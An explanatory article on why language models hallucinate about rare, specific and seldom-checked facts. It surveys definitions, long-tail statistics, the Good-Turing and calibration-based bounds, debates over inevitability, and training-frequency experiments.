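# Language model hallucinations in rare and seldom-checked facts

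## What counts as a hallucination and what makes a fact rare

A large language model is a computer program that has learned to predict which words come next from a very large collection of text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are assistants of this kind, and many people now use them to look things up. Their answers on everyday matters are mostly right. Some answers are false, and these tend to be written as fluently and confidently as the rest. Researchers call them hallucinations. They seem to be more common in some subjects than in others. Reports repeatedly mention false birthdays of minor figures, dissertation titles, and references to papers and court cases, but hardly ever false capital cities.

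In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for the birthday of the paper's first author, Adam Tauman Kalai, a researcher at OpenAI, and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. His birthday is in the autumn. The model would very probably have done better on Albert Einstein's birthday, which large models seldom get wrong, according to the same paper. The two questions have the same form, and each has one right date and 364 wrong ones, but the answers differ in how often they occur in the training text. Einstein's birthday is in encyclopaedias, school worksheets and calendars, while a living computer scientist's may appear only once or not at all.

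*Embers of Autoregression* (2023) tested whether GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, knew the birthdays of four groups of public figures. The groups came from a set of Wikipedia biographies, sorted by how often each name occurs in C4, a large public sample of web text. GPT-4 gave the right date for 99% of the most-mentioned group and 23% of the least-mentioned. It was right about the American singer Carrie Underwood. For Jacques Hanegraaf, a Dutch cyclist born on 14 December 1960, it answered 16 November 1960, which a reader would have no reason to doubt. Wikipedia lists the birthday of every person in the test, but this version of GPT-4 did not search Wikipedia and relied only on what it had retained from training.

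### Falsehoods about the world and misreadings of a text

A hallucination is a plausible, confidently stated claim that is false. This definition excludes gibberish and honest guesses. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) argue that a suitably hedged error is a hypothesis for the reader to consider, and that only an unqualified error is a hallucination. For example, in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three assistants what PGGB stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three answers were wrong, and none included an "I don't know".

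Definitions of hallucination differ most over whether the statement must be false. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025), a survey of the field, counts a statement as a hallucination if nothing in the training data supports it, even if it is true. By this definition, a model that correctly guesses a stranger's birthday has hallucinated. This makes some sense, because correct and incorrect guesses come from the same process. But falsity is a more workable criterion, because applying the survey's definition requires searching the training data, and a correct date does the user no harm.

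A claim can conflict with a text the user has supplied or with the world. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) has an example of each. In the first, an article says that the FDA, the American drug regulator, approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, but a model's summary says that the agency rejected it. In the second, a model states that the Parisian Tiger, an animal that never existed, was hunted to extinction in 1885. Surveys call the two kinds faithfulness and factuality errors, or intrinsic and extrinsic ones, but the two pairs of labels do not quite match, and writers disagree about what they mean. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) uses "extrinsic" for added content that cannot be verified against the source document, while Kalai and his co-authors use it for claims that contradict the training data or external reality. *The Map of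 Misbelief* (2025) objects that the split between faithfulness and factuality confuses where an error came from with the test applied to it. Obscurity matters mainly for errors about the world, because a model summarising an article has the facts it needs in the text.

*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) points out that the definition of hallucination shapes what a benchmark measures. Any published figure therefore depends on the definition used. For example, a developer could truthfully report that a model makes very few errors when summarizing supplied documents, even if the same model often invents birthdays.

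A hallucination rate also depends on its denominator. It can be the share of answers, or of single claims, that are hallucinations. A biography with one false date among twenty claims has a rate of 5% by claims and 100% by answers. If a model is asked 100 questions, declines 60 and gets 20 wrong, it has hallucinated on 20% of all the questions but on half of those it tried to answer.

### How a model comes to answer

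Training has two stages. In pretraining, the developer adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, so that it better predicts each next token (a word or part of one) in a collection of text. The result is a base model. If the input is "Adam Tauman Kalai was born on", the base model will continue with a date, because dates follow such words. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. People rate answers or write example answers, and the developer adjusts the parameters to favour the kind of answer those people prefer. This stage also affects when the assistant abstains (declines to answer), as DeepSeek-V3 should have done when asked for Kalai's birthday.

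An assistant that answers closed-book uses only its parameters. With retrieval, it first fetches documents from the web or a database, then writes its answer with them in its context. An assistant using retrieval would read Hanegraaf's birthday from a page instead of recalling it, but it could misread the page, or the page itself could be wrong. Many current assistants search for only some questions, and a user may not notice which.

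A model can get a fact wrong even if the fact was in its training text. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training data, but it very probably included Wikipedia. Even so, in 2023 a Wikipedia entry was usually not enough for GPT-4 to answer correctly about the least-mentioned people. *The Map of Misbelief* starts from the premise that models should correctly answer questions about anything Wikipedia covers, since they typically pretrain on all of it. That may be a fair standard to hold models to, but GPT-4 did not meet it in 2023.

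### The long tail

Some facts appear in text constantly, but most appear rarely. Suppose that a text collection contains a million facts and that their frequencies follow a simple power law, so that the *r*th most common fact appears 1,000,000/*r* times. The most common fact then appears a million times, the 1,000th appears 1,000 times, the 100,000th appears ten times, and the last appears once.

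The million facts are mentioned about 14.4 million times in total. The top thousand facts, 0.1% of the total, account for 52% of the mentions. The 900,000 facts below rank 100,000, known as the long tail, account for 16%, and each has fewer than ten mentions. Rounding down, about half of the million facts appear only once. These facts are called singletons, and much of the statistical theory of hallucination relies on them.

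In this collection, the chance of asking about a tail fact depends greatly on how the fact is picked. A mention chosen at random refers to a tail fact about one time in six, whereas a random pick from a list containing each fact once is a tail fact nine times in ten.

Real text is less neat but has the same general shape. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026) checked this directly using OLMo, an open model whose developers publish its training text. The study indexed all 7.4 trillion tokens of that text, counted the names and aliases of 2,000 entities of five types, and found a long tail in the counts.

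"Long-tail knowledge" has no settled definition, as *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) acknowledges. The survey uses the term for low-frequency information in general, but treats low frequency as necessary rather than sufficient. It groups this knowledge by why it is sparse. The sparsity can be linguistic, as with small languages and dialects, or cultural, as with holidays in regions that have little presence on the web. It can come from specialization, as with rare diseases, local statutes or the procedural rules of lower courts. It can also be temporal, which covers both events after a model's training ended and history that the modern web seldom discusses. These categories overlap a good deal. The survey also includes models' trouble with following instructions in low-resource languages, which has little to do with facts.

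The survey's criticism of simple counting is more useful for questions of fact. A fact that is rare on the general web may be basic knowledge in materials science or contract law. The count is the same, but an error matters far more in those fields, and a specialist would find the question easy.

### Measuring rarity when the training data are secret

Most leading developers do not publish their training data, so outsiders cannot count how often a fact appears in the training text of GPT or Claude, as they can for OLMo. Instead, they use a popularity proxy, a measurable stand-in for that frequency.

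| Proxy | What it measures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Count of documents or mentions in an open text collection | How often a name occurs in text that probably resembles the secret data | Differences between the two collections; people who share a name; pages that name a person but omit the fact in question |
| Wikipedia page views | How many readers looked a subject up | The amount of text about it: a scandal can send a crowd to a very short page |
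| Existence of a Wikipedia page | Whether editors thought the subject notable | Every difference among subjects that do have a page |
| Citation count | How often scholars cite a work | New work, and books or reports with a large readership outside universities |
| Rank of the court | How much authority a ruling carries | Famous trials in low courts, such as the Scopes trial of 1925, and forgotten rulings of high ones |

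The birthday test shows the weakness of the yes-or-no Wikipedia criterion. Everyone in the test would have met it, yet GPT-4's accuracy ranged from 99% down to 23%.

The finer measures also agree poorly with one another. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (2025) found a correlation of only 0.29 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none) between how often an entity occurs in Wikidata, the database of structured facts that accompanies Wikipedia, and how often it occurs in Dolma, an open collection of training text. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) found a correlation of 0.34 between page views for 2024 and mentions in 200,000 English Wikipedia articles. It found a correlation of 0.26 between page views and the number of verified facts that point to an entity in the paper's own database. Some of this weakness may come from the sample of articles,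 which holds about 100 million tokens. That is far smaller than a real training set, so many obscure entities will hardly occur in it.

*Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) gives stronger support for using page views as a measure of familiarity. It uses the probability that each of 22 models assigns to an entity's name, rather than word counts from a sample. The rank correlation between this probability and page views averaged 0.70, and ranged from 0.51 to 0.85 across models. This method measures a model's familiarity more directly, but only its familiarity with names. A model may have seen a person's name thousands of times and their birthday only twice.

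A proxy for frequency, such as page views, can probably separate famous subjects from obscure ones when researchers compare large groups, but it is much less useful for ranking two subjects of middling fame. A noisy proxy also usually makes any relation between frequency and accuracy look weaker than it is. So if a study that relies on page views finds only a weak effect of popularity, that is not strong evidence that frequency matters little.

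### Rare, specific and seldom checked

Kalai's birthday is rare in text. It is also specific, with one right value among many plausible wrong ones, and few readers would ever check it. A fact can have some of these properties without the others, but discussions of hallucination often conflate them, understandably, since obscure facts so often have all three.

Models get Einstein's birthday right, though it is exactly as specific as Kalai's. Errors in references to published work are harder to explain by rarity. Authors list their papers on web pages and CVs, publishers announce them and other papers cite them. Few references should therefore appear only once in training data, as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* observes, yet they have been a prominent source of hallucinations. The paper attributes this to neural networks storing titles less reliably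 than databases do. But it infers how often references appear without counting them, and many papers are almost never cited, so rarity may explain more of these errors than the paper allows. Still, models can get fairly common references wrong, perhaps partly because a reference contains many details. When Kalai and colleagues asked three assistants for the title of Kalai's dissertation, they got three different titles and three different years, none of them correct.

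A fact can also be rare without being specific. Which half of the year Hanegraaf was born in is as obscure as the exact date, but a random guess would be right half the time.

Whether anyone checks a fact depends on the reader and the occasion, not directly on the training text. Hardly anyone will look up a passing remark that the Battle of Hastings took place in 1066, but this does no harm because the date is so common in text that models get it right. A village plumber's telephone number is rare and specific, but anyone who dials it finds out at once if it is wrong. A false citation may go unnoticed in a student's essay but be caught in court, where the other side's lawyers look it up. Badhe and colleagues suggest that rarity and lack of checking should still tend to go together, because people turn to a model for obscure facts precisely because they lack the knowledge to verify the answer.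 That is plausible, but it is a claim about human behaviour that word counts from a corpus cannot settle.

This distinction helps in interpreting the tests. Every question in the birthday experiment has the same form, so the number of possible wrong dates cannot explain the fall from 99% to 23%. Many other comparisons are less well controlled, because they compare short, familiar questions with obscure ones that also require a more exact answer. None of these tests can show whether a reader would have caught the error.

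Two claims are at issue. The first is that language models' factual errors cluster in facts that are rare, specific and seldom checked. The second is that, because of this clustering, a low average hallucination rate misleads people who ask about obscure things. For the second claim to hold, the test questions must also be more ordinary than the user's own, as Yona and colleagues suspect is true of the standard tests, which cover well-known facts and common misconceptions. The user must also take the average as a guide to the next answer. An average may still be useful to a company that wants to know how often its assistant misinforms people across all their questions, provided that the test resembles those questions, but a genealogist asking about a great-great-uncle would want the error rate on similarly obscure questions.

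## The statistical argument that rarely seen facts produce errors

A collection of text contains some evidence of how often the facts it leaves out will come up, even though no developer can list those facts. The statistical theory of hallucination relies on this evidence.

### Estimating what a sample has missed

Suppose a sample contains ten statements of people's birthdays. Four are about Einstein, three are about Marie Curie, and the other three are about people who appear once each. The missing mass is the probability that an eleventh statement from the same source will be about someone new. The Good-Turing estimate of it is 30%, the share of statements whose subject appears exactly once. Using the sample frequencies as probabilities would instead make it zero, because the people already in the sample account for all ten statements. Alan Turing had the idea for the estimate, and the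 statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953.

We can see why it works by removing each statement in turn and checking whether its subject appears among the other nine. If the statement is about Einstein, three others about him remain, so he would not have been new. The subject would have been new in three of the ten removals, one for each person who appears only once. Because the statements came in random order, each can stand in for the next one.

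Let *p* be the probability of a given fact. A sample of *N* statements misses that fact with probability (1 − *p*)ᴺ, so the expected missing mass is the sum of *p*(1 − *p*)ᴺ over all facts. The expected share of singletons is the sum of *p*(1 − *p*)ᴺ⁻¹. The two sums differ by at most 1/*N*, whatever the probabilities are, so the estimate works even when the distribution has a long tail of rare facts.

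The estimate needs a large sample. The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* shows that, with 99% probability, the estimate is within about 6 percentage points of the truth for 10,000 statements and within 0.6 points for a million, but for ten statements the margin is too wide to rule out any value.

The Good-Turing estimate divides the number of singletons by the number of statements, not the number of different facts. In the power-law collection described earlier, about half of the million facts are singletons, but they make up less than 4% of the statements, so the estimate is under 4%.

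### From unseen facts to false statements

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) applied this estimate to language models. Its result concerns arbitrary facts, which nobody could work out from other facts, such as that a woman ate a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday. Countless statements like this are plausible, but very few are true, and a model can't tell which from the rest of its training text. The fact that 572 is less than 120,523 is not arbitrary, because a model can learn the rule for comparing numbers.

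The first step of the argument depends on calibration. A model is calibrated if, among all the statements to which it assigns about the same probability, that probability matches how often, on average, those statements occur in the source of the training text. If 20% of the lunches reported in new text never appeared in the training data, a calibrated model must assign roughly 20% or more of its probability to lunches absent from that data. The second step is that the model cannot distinguish which of these absent lunches really happened. Because false ones vastly outnumber true ones, nearly all of that probability goes to falsehoods.

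Kalai and Vempala prove that, with at least 99% probability,

hallucination rate ≥ singleton share − miscalibration − 300 × (true facts ÷ possible falsehoods) − 6.2/√*n*

where *n* is the number of training documents. The third term is negligible when falsehoods outnumber facts by many orders of magnitude, as they do for lunches. The last term allows for sampling error in the Good-Turing estimate.

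The setting is deliberately simple. The training text contains no falsehoods, each document states at most one fact, the model writes without a prompt, and every unseen claim is equally likely to be true. Real training text contains errors, which might make hallucination more likely, but Kalai and Vempala allow that real conditions could also make it less likely. For instance, a model might hallucinate less if documents contain several facts.

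It is hard to say how many facts appear only once on the web. Kalai and Vempala suggest public meeting notes and unremarkable posts as likely sources of such facts. They also point out that developers try to remove duplicates from training text, so a fact repeated in many copies of one page may still appear only once in that text.

### Generating text and judging it

The 2024 proof does not include questions or the answer "I don't know". *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026), whose four authors include Kalai and Vempala, adds both by comparing the task of writing a valid answer with the task of judging whether a given answer is valid.

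The judging task works like an exam. Half of the items are real examples from the training source, and half are false answers picked at random. Any language model can sit this exam. One looks up the probability that the model assigns to each answer and marks the answer as valid if the probability exceeds 1/*E*, where *E* is the number of possible wrong answers. The theorem then connects the two tasks:

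generation error rate ≥ 2 × judging error rate − *V*/*E* − δ

Here *V* is the number of valid answers to a question, and δ measures miscalibration. It is the gap between how often the model generates answers that it rates above the threshold and how often such answers occur in the training source. (If *V* and *E* vary between questions, the theorem uses the largest *V* and the smallest *E*.)

The proof treats the two kinds of judging error separately. The model generates each false answer wrongly marked as valid with a probability above 1/*E*, but that answer has a weight of only 1/(2*E*) in the exam. Each such mistake therefore adds at least twice as much to the generation error as to the judging error.

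The other mistake is to mark a true answer as invalid. Suppose that such answers, all rated below the threshold, make up a fifth of the source text. A calibrated model must then produce low-rated answers about a fifth of the time. Low-rated valid answers can make up only a small share of the model's output, at most *V*/*E*, because each has a probability of 1/*E* or less. The rest of the low-rated answers must be errors.

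In a simple example, the formula's minimum error rate is close to the actual rate. Suppose the training data never give a person's birthday and the model spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. Each date gets 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so the model rejects every date, including the right one, and gets half of the exam wrong. There are two valid answers, the true date and "I don't know", and δ is zero, so the formula gives a minimum error rate of 1 − 2/364, or 99.5%. The actual rate is 364/365, or 99.7%.

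The same theorem covers errors that have nothing to do with rarity. A trigram model, a common type in the 1980s and 1990s, predicts each word from only the two before it. To continue "She lost it and was completely out of", it uses only "out of", just as it would if the sentence began with "He", so it cannot reliably choose between "her mind" and "his mind". If the two openings are equally common, it will be wrong at least half the time, however much training text it has. The *Nature* paper suggests that invented references are errors of the same kind.

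### The bound for arbitrary facts

To get from judging errors back to singletons, the paper considers questions that each have one correct answer, picked at random and independently of all the others. Knowing one person's birthday then says nothing about the next person's. Each training example pairs a question with either its correct answer or "I don't know". A question is a singleton if the training data answer it exactly once. With at least 99% probability,

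error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*E* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

The first term, *s*, is the singleton rate, which is the number of singletons divided by the number of training examples, *N*. The second is *V*/*E* from the previous formula, with *V* equal to two. The third allows for sampling error and shrinks as *N* grows. The last term is again the miscalibration.

The main step in the proof is to treat the answers to questions that the training data never answer as if they were drawn at random after training. This is valid because training cannot depend on those answers. Whatever the model judges about them, it will be wrong half the time on average. The judging error rate is therefore at least about half the missing mass. Doubling this bound gives the missing mass, which the singleton rate estimates.

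For birthdays, *E* is 364, so the second term is about 0.5 percentage points. The table assumes a singleton rate of 20% and leaves out δ, which would lower the minimum further. The last column comes from another result in the same theorem, which is that a calibrated model exists whose error rate is no higher than the value shown, again with 99% probability.

| Training examples | Sampling term | Minimum error rate, before subtracting δ | Error rate that some calibrated model can achieve |
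|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 1.5 points | 18.0% | at most 20.1% |
| 1 million | 11.8 points | 7.7% | at most 21.2% |
| 100,000 | 32.9 points | none (the formula is negative) | at most 24.1% |

The minimum drops from 18.0% to 7.7% because a million examples provide less evidence, so the proof can guarantee only a weaker minimum. This doesn't mean that a model trained on less data hallucinates less. Below about 330,000 examples the proof guarantees nothing, although a model trained on so little would surely make many mistakes. With 100 million examples, the two limits are close together, and the simple rule that the hallucination rate is at least the singleton rate is a fair summary for a calibrated model.

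In the paper's example of that rule, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, base models should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. In the formal statement, the first 20% is a share of training examples, and the second is a share of answers when questions come up as often as they do in the training text. Neither is a share of people, though both are easy to misread that way. Country capitals all appear many times, so their singleton rate is zero and the formula sets no minimum hallucination rate for them.

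### Where the errors fall

The theorem predicts errors on facts that never appeared in the training data, and its proof uses the singletons only to estimate how much is missing. The abstract of the *Nature* paper could easily give the impression that the predicted errors are on the singletons themselves, because it describes facts "lacking repeated support in training data (such as one-off details)" as a source of unavoidable errors.

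The model behind the table's last column has an overall error rate of about 20%, and all its errors are on questions with no answer in the training data. According to the supplement, it memorises every answer in the training data, including those that appear only once, and never gets any of them wrong. For other questions, it outputs "I don't know" as often as the source text does and otherwise picks an answer at random. When it guesses a birthday this way, it is wrong 364 times out of 365.

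The theorem may explain why DeepSeek-V3 got Adam Kalai's birthday wrong, if the date was missing from its training text. It does not explain GPT-4's mistake about Jacques Hanegraaf, whose birthday was very probably in the training data. Errors like that need another explanation, such as the model lacking the capacity to store the fact or failing to recall it when asked. Experiments are needed to show whether models in practice make more errors on facts that appear once or twice than on facts that appear a hundred times. According to the *Nature* paper, Miao and Kearns's experiments largely support the predicted link between singletons, calibration and hallucination.

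### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem covers only facts without a pattern. Models learn spelling and grammar from regularities, so they can write correct sentences that never occurred in training. Many facts partly follow a pattern. Kalai and Vempala mention people who eat the same lunch in the same place every day. A model could learn the habit and correctly report a lunch that no document mentions. A village church in England is probably Anglican, and a model that guesses so will do much better than chance, but it has no similar pattern to use in guessing when the church was consecrated.

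The theorem also sets no useful minimum for a model that abstains. A model that has memorised every birthday in its training data and says "I don't know" to every other question never hallucinates. In the birthday example, about 20% of the source text answers questions that the training data never answered, and the model declines all of them. Its output therefore differs from the source by about 20 points, which makes δ about 20%, and the minimum disappears.

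This model is miscalibrated in the theorem's sense, as a predictor of text, but well calibrated in the everyday sense, since it answers the questions it can answer correctly and declines the rest. This difference leads to the slightly odd conclusion in the *Nature* paper that assistants ought to be poorly calibrated in the theorem's sense.

Base models can be expected to have a small δ because pretraining rewards a model for giving high probability to text that occurs. If a model generated its high-rated answers more often than the source contains them, scaling those probabilities down slightly would improve its score, so training would not yet have reached an optimum. The paper shows that δ equals the slope of the training loss with respect to this scaling.

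The direct evidence that base models are calibrated is more limited. The measurements the paper cites date from 2022 and 2023. One, from OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report, shows that the model was well calibrated before reinforcement learning, a form of post-training, and less well calibrated afterward. But it measured calibration on a multiple-choice test, which Kalai and Vempala caution is not the kind of calibration their proof requires.

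Kalai and colleagues wrote in the 2025 preprint that their analysis applies to models with search and retrieval. This is true of the link between generating and judging, which holds for any system that assigns probabilities to answers. The singleton bound may not apply, however, because its proof requires that the model have no access to any answer missing from the training data, and a search engine may supply those answers. The number of singletons in the training data is therefore a poor guide to the error rate of a model that can look up a birthday, although some birthdays will not be online either.

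The theorem also assumes that people ask about things as often as the training text mentions them. The *Nature* paper acknowledges that this is unrealistic and predicts even higher error rates where the assumption fails. That seems right for a genealogist, but someone who asks only about capitals and film stars will meet far fewer gaps than the overall missing mass suggests.

### Whether hallucination is inevitable

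In the introduction to *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala explain that post-training can reduce hallucination by giving up calibration, and they warn against reading the title as a claim about all language models. Kalai and colleagues went further in 2025, arguing that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. Their counterexample is a program with a calculator and a database of questions and answers. It could answer questions such as the chemical symbol for gold or the sum of 3 and 8, and reply "I don't know" to everything else. In OpenAI's summary of the work, they likewise write that hallucination is avoidable because models can abstain when uncertain. They attribute the hallucinations that survive post-training largely to grading that rewards guessing.

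Most of these authors have worked at OpenAI, which has a commercial interest in hallucination being curable. Their counterexample is still sound, though it would not be very useful as an assistant.

Other theorists call hallucination inevitable. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, describe several such results. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli argue from computability theory, the study of what programs can and cannot compute. Wu, Grama and Szpankowski reach the same conclusion through learning theory, without assuming calibration. Judging by their title, Suzuki and co-authors take a middle position, that hallucinations are inevitable but can be made "statistically negligible".

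The two camps are partly answering different questions. Kalai and colleagues accept that no computer can solve some problems, but they count "I don't know" as a valid reply to them. They also cite theoretical work by Kalavasis and co-authors, among others, on a trade-off between avoiding errors and keeping breadth. For broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data will either produce invalid output or fail to produce the full range of valid output. The database with a calculator avoids errors by giving up almost all breadth. A model that never hallucinates is therefore possible, and the disagreement is over how much it would have to leave unanswered.

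Das and Srivastava asked whether a model could avoid hallucinating by not being calibrated. They concluded that it could not if it keeps producing statements that are absent from its training data. They call the probability of producing such a statement the innovation rate. In Kalai and Vempala's setting, a calibrated model must innovate if there is any missing mass, and a model that innovates will very probably hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated.

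The size of the effect depends on how few of the unseen statements are true. Let *K* be the largest possible number of true statements and *U* the number of unseen ones. With probability at least 1 − *d*, the hallucination rate is at least the innovation rate multiplied by 1 − *K*/(*dU*). If *K*/*U* is one in a thousand, then with 95% probability at least 98% of the unseen statements the model produces are false. Making the model more or less confident does not change this, because most of its guesses are false if it spreads them widely, and if it concentrates them on one unseen statement, that statement is almost certainly false.

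This does not refute Kalai and colleagues, because a model that repeats what it has memorised and otherwise says "I don't know" does not innovate, provided that its training data contain that phrase. But the result does show that breaking calibration is not enough to reduce hallucination. Post-training could break calibration and leave the model inventing birthdays just as often, so the earlier papers do not imply that post-training reduces hallucination because it breaks calibration. To reduce hallucination, it has to stop the model from producing claims it has no basis for.

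Das and Srivastava also obtain a minimum hallucination rate that does not depend on the amount of training data. Kalai and Vempala's minimum, under the weaker of their two sets of assumptions, vanishes once the training data are large enough, which might suggest that more data could eliminate hallucination. However, when Das and Srivastava express their minimum in terms of the missing mass, they have to divide by *K* + 1. With a million possible facts and a missing mass of 20%, the guaranteed rate is at most about 0.00002%, which is too small to be of practical use. Their bound based on the innovation rate is much stronger.

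Even that bound needs care, because the framework counts a statement as true only if the source of the training text could produce it, and counts everything else as a hallucination. If the source is Wikipedia, a correct statement that appears nowhere on Wikipedia is a hallucination. The proof also assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, which excludes sums, logical deductions and educated guesses. For example, a model that correctly adds two numbers nobody has added before produces a statement that is both new and true. The assumption is close to reality for birthdays and telephone numbers.

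Das and Srivastava's experiments do little to show how far the result extends. In the first, they trained simple models, which choose each word from the few words before it, on 2,350 customer reviews. A human and four language models judged the output, and the hallucination rate closely followed the innovation rate. But the judges decided only whether each text could be a review, not whether it was true. In the second experiment, on made-up biographies, the two rates were identical. Das and Srivastava acknowledge that this might have been expected, since the biographies had no pattern to learn.

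They suggest treating a model with retrieval as one system whose training data include every document it can fetch. Search then reduces the number of unseen facts, but the system can still hallucinate if it makes claims that appear in neither its training text nor those documents. They also suggest that feedback on whether outputs are true may reduce hallucination even in a model that still produces new statements. Their theorems do not cover this possibility.

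## Experiments that count or change how often a fact appears in training

The theorem does not cover facts that appear once or ten times in a model's training text, as Hanegraaf's birthday probably did in GPT-4's. To test models on such facts, researchers need either a model whose training text is public, so they can count how often each fact appears, or a model small enough to retrain on altered text.

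### Counting the documents behind an answer

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) made one of the first large counts of how often facts appear in training data. They used two sets of short factual questions, TriviaQA and Natural Questions. For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted the training documents that mention both Dante and Florence. A plain text search would miss pages that call him Alighieri, so they ran an entity linker, a program that matches each name in a text to an entry in a database. The linker took about three weeks to process 2.1 terabytes of text from five collections.

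A document can mention Dante and Florence without saying that he was born there. To check how often this happens, the researchers read one counted document for each of 300 trivia questions. A third of these documents contained enough to answer the question, 27% had some relevant information, and 40% had none, either because the linker had picked the wrong entity or because the document named the right pair for another reason. The paper puts the precision of its method at about 60%, but a model could have learned the answer only from the third that contained enough to answer the question. If the same share holds for obscure questions, about three of every ten counted documents state the fact.

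Even with this much noise, the counts predicted accuracy well. BLOOM-176B, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of trivia questions correctly when there were about ten relevant documents and over 55% when there were 10,000, a gain of roughly ten percentage points for each tenfold increase in documents. The open GPT-Neo models showed the same pattern, as did the second set of questions. Each prompt began with four answered questions, and none showed the model declining to answer, so most of the wrong answers were probably hallucinations. A few may have been right answers in an unexpected form, because the marking required an exact match.

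The subject's fame alone predicted accuracy less well. Among questions whose two entities appeared together in fewer than five documents, the number of documents mentioning the subject no longer predicted whether the model answered correctly. This supports the earlier concern about proxies that measure only how familiar a name is.

Kandpal and colleagues tested whether questions about obscure subjects are simply harder, using questions that five people had answered with the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them. They compared one person's answer with the other four. Unlike the models, people did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. The paper suggests that obscure subjects attract simpler questions and have shorter articles. When given the right paragraph to read, GPT-Neo models also did better on the rarer questions than on the more common ones, so the rare questions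 were not unusually confusing. But these people were reading, while the closed-book models were working from memory. People would probably also do badly on obscure subjects from memory, though the comparison did not test this.

### Removing the documents and training again

A correlation like this could have another cause, so Kandpal and colleagues also changed the training text. They trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4. They then picked 100 trivia questions from each band of document counts (1 to 10, 10 to 100 and so on) and deleted every document relevant to those questions, which removed about 30% of C4. Finally, they trained a second model on the remaining text.

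The second model did much worse than the first on questions about common facts, but about the same on questions about rare facts, because the first model already got most of those wrong.

The result for common facts is good evidence of cause and effect, though the second model also trained for 30% fewer steps and was slightly worse in general. The researchers tried to allow for this by looking only at questions whose documents they had deleted, but the general decline would affect those answers too. A third model, trained on C4 with a random 30% removed, would have been a better comparison. Since the general decline was slight, it probably explains little of the drop.

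The experiment shows much less about rare facts. A model that cannot answer a question after training on five relevant documents can hardly do worse after training on none. The five documents may have had no effect, or they may have made the right answer more likely but not the most likely. Deleting every document also tests only the difference between some and none. Showing directly that a model's answers about a rare fact become reliable when the fact becomes common would require adding documents about it.

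In *Rewriting History* (2025), Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues describe a method that needs less computing and could do either. They start from a model whose developers saved copies of it during training. They choose facts that the model learned between two of these copies, edit the documents from that stretch that mention both entities in a fact, and repeat only that stretch of training. Their results support a link between such documents and what the model learns, but the documents they could identify did not fully explain what it learned. Text that never states the fact may explain some of the rest. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) points out that a model can often work out or guess an answer from related material, so counting how many times it encountered a fact before first answering correctly can be misleading.

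### A forecast about model size

Larger models did better at every level of rarity. For questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, Kandpal and colleagues plotted the accuracy of the BLOOM models against the logarithm of their size, and the points fell almost exactly on a straight line. Extending the line, they estimated that a model would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters to match people or a strong question-answering system. The paper's introduction instead gives the figure as 10¹⁵. Even the lower figure is more than 5,000 times the size of the largest BLOOM model.

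This forecast dates from 2022, when the paper first appeared, and concerns models trained on roughly one pass through their data. The paper suggests that more passes might help. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) reports a later estimate by Lu and co-authors that a model with about a trillion parameters could memorise every fact in Wikidata in 100 passes. The two figures are not directly comparable, because memorising a database is a different task from answering search questions. Still, they differ by at least a factor of a thousand, and a line fitted to models trained on about one pass could easily miss the effect of repetition. Direct tests of later models are better evidence of what they have learned.

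### How many exposures a fact needs

Researchers can control exactly how often a model sees each fact by inventing the facts themselves. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, generated biographies of up to 20 million imaginary people. Each biography gives the person's birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work. Not counting the name, these details hold about 47.6 bits of information per person, where one bit is the information in the result of one coin toss. They then measured how many bits models with up to half a billion parameters could store.

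The models stored about two bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each fact, and about one after 100. Storage fell much further when the biographies made up only an eighth of the training text and the rest was junk with no useful facts. Based on these results, the table shows how many people's details, excluding names, a model with 100 million parameters could hold.

| Exposures per fact | Junk in the training text | Bits stored per parameter | People stored |
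|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | none | 2 | 4.2 million |
| 100 | none | 1 | 2.1 million |
| 1,000 | seven-eighths | 0.8 | 1.6 million |
| 600 | seven-eighths | 0.7 | 1.4 million |
| 300 | seven-eighths | 0.3 | 0.7 million |
| 100 | seven-eighths | 0.05 | 0.1 million |

Cutting the exposures from 1,000 to 100 halves the capacity when there is no junk in the training data, and reduces it by a factor of about 15 when there is. Most web text is closer to the case with junk, which may be why models learn rare facts so poorly from it. When Allen-Zhu and Li put a special marker in front of every biography, the loss from junk at 100 exposures fell from a factor of 20 to a factor of two, because the model had learned to prioritize storing text that followed the marker. A web address at the top of a page might have the same effect, in which case models could learn a rarely mentioned fact from a reliable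 site better than its count would suggest.

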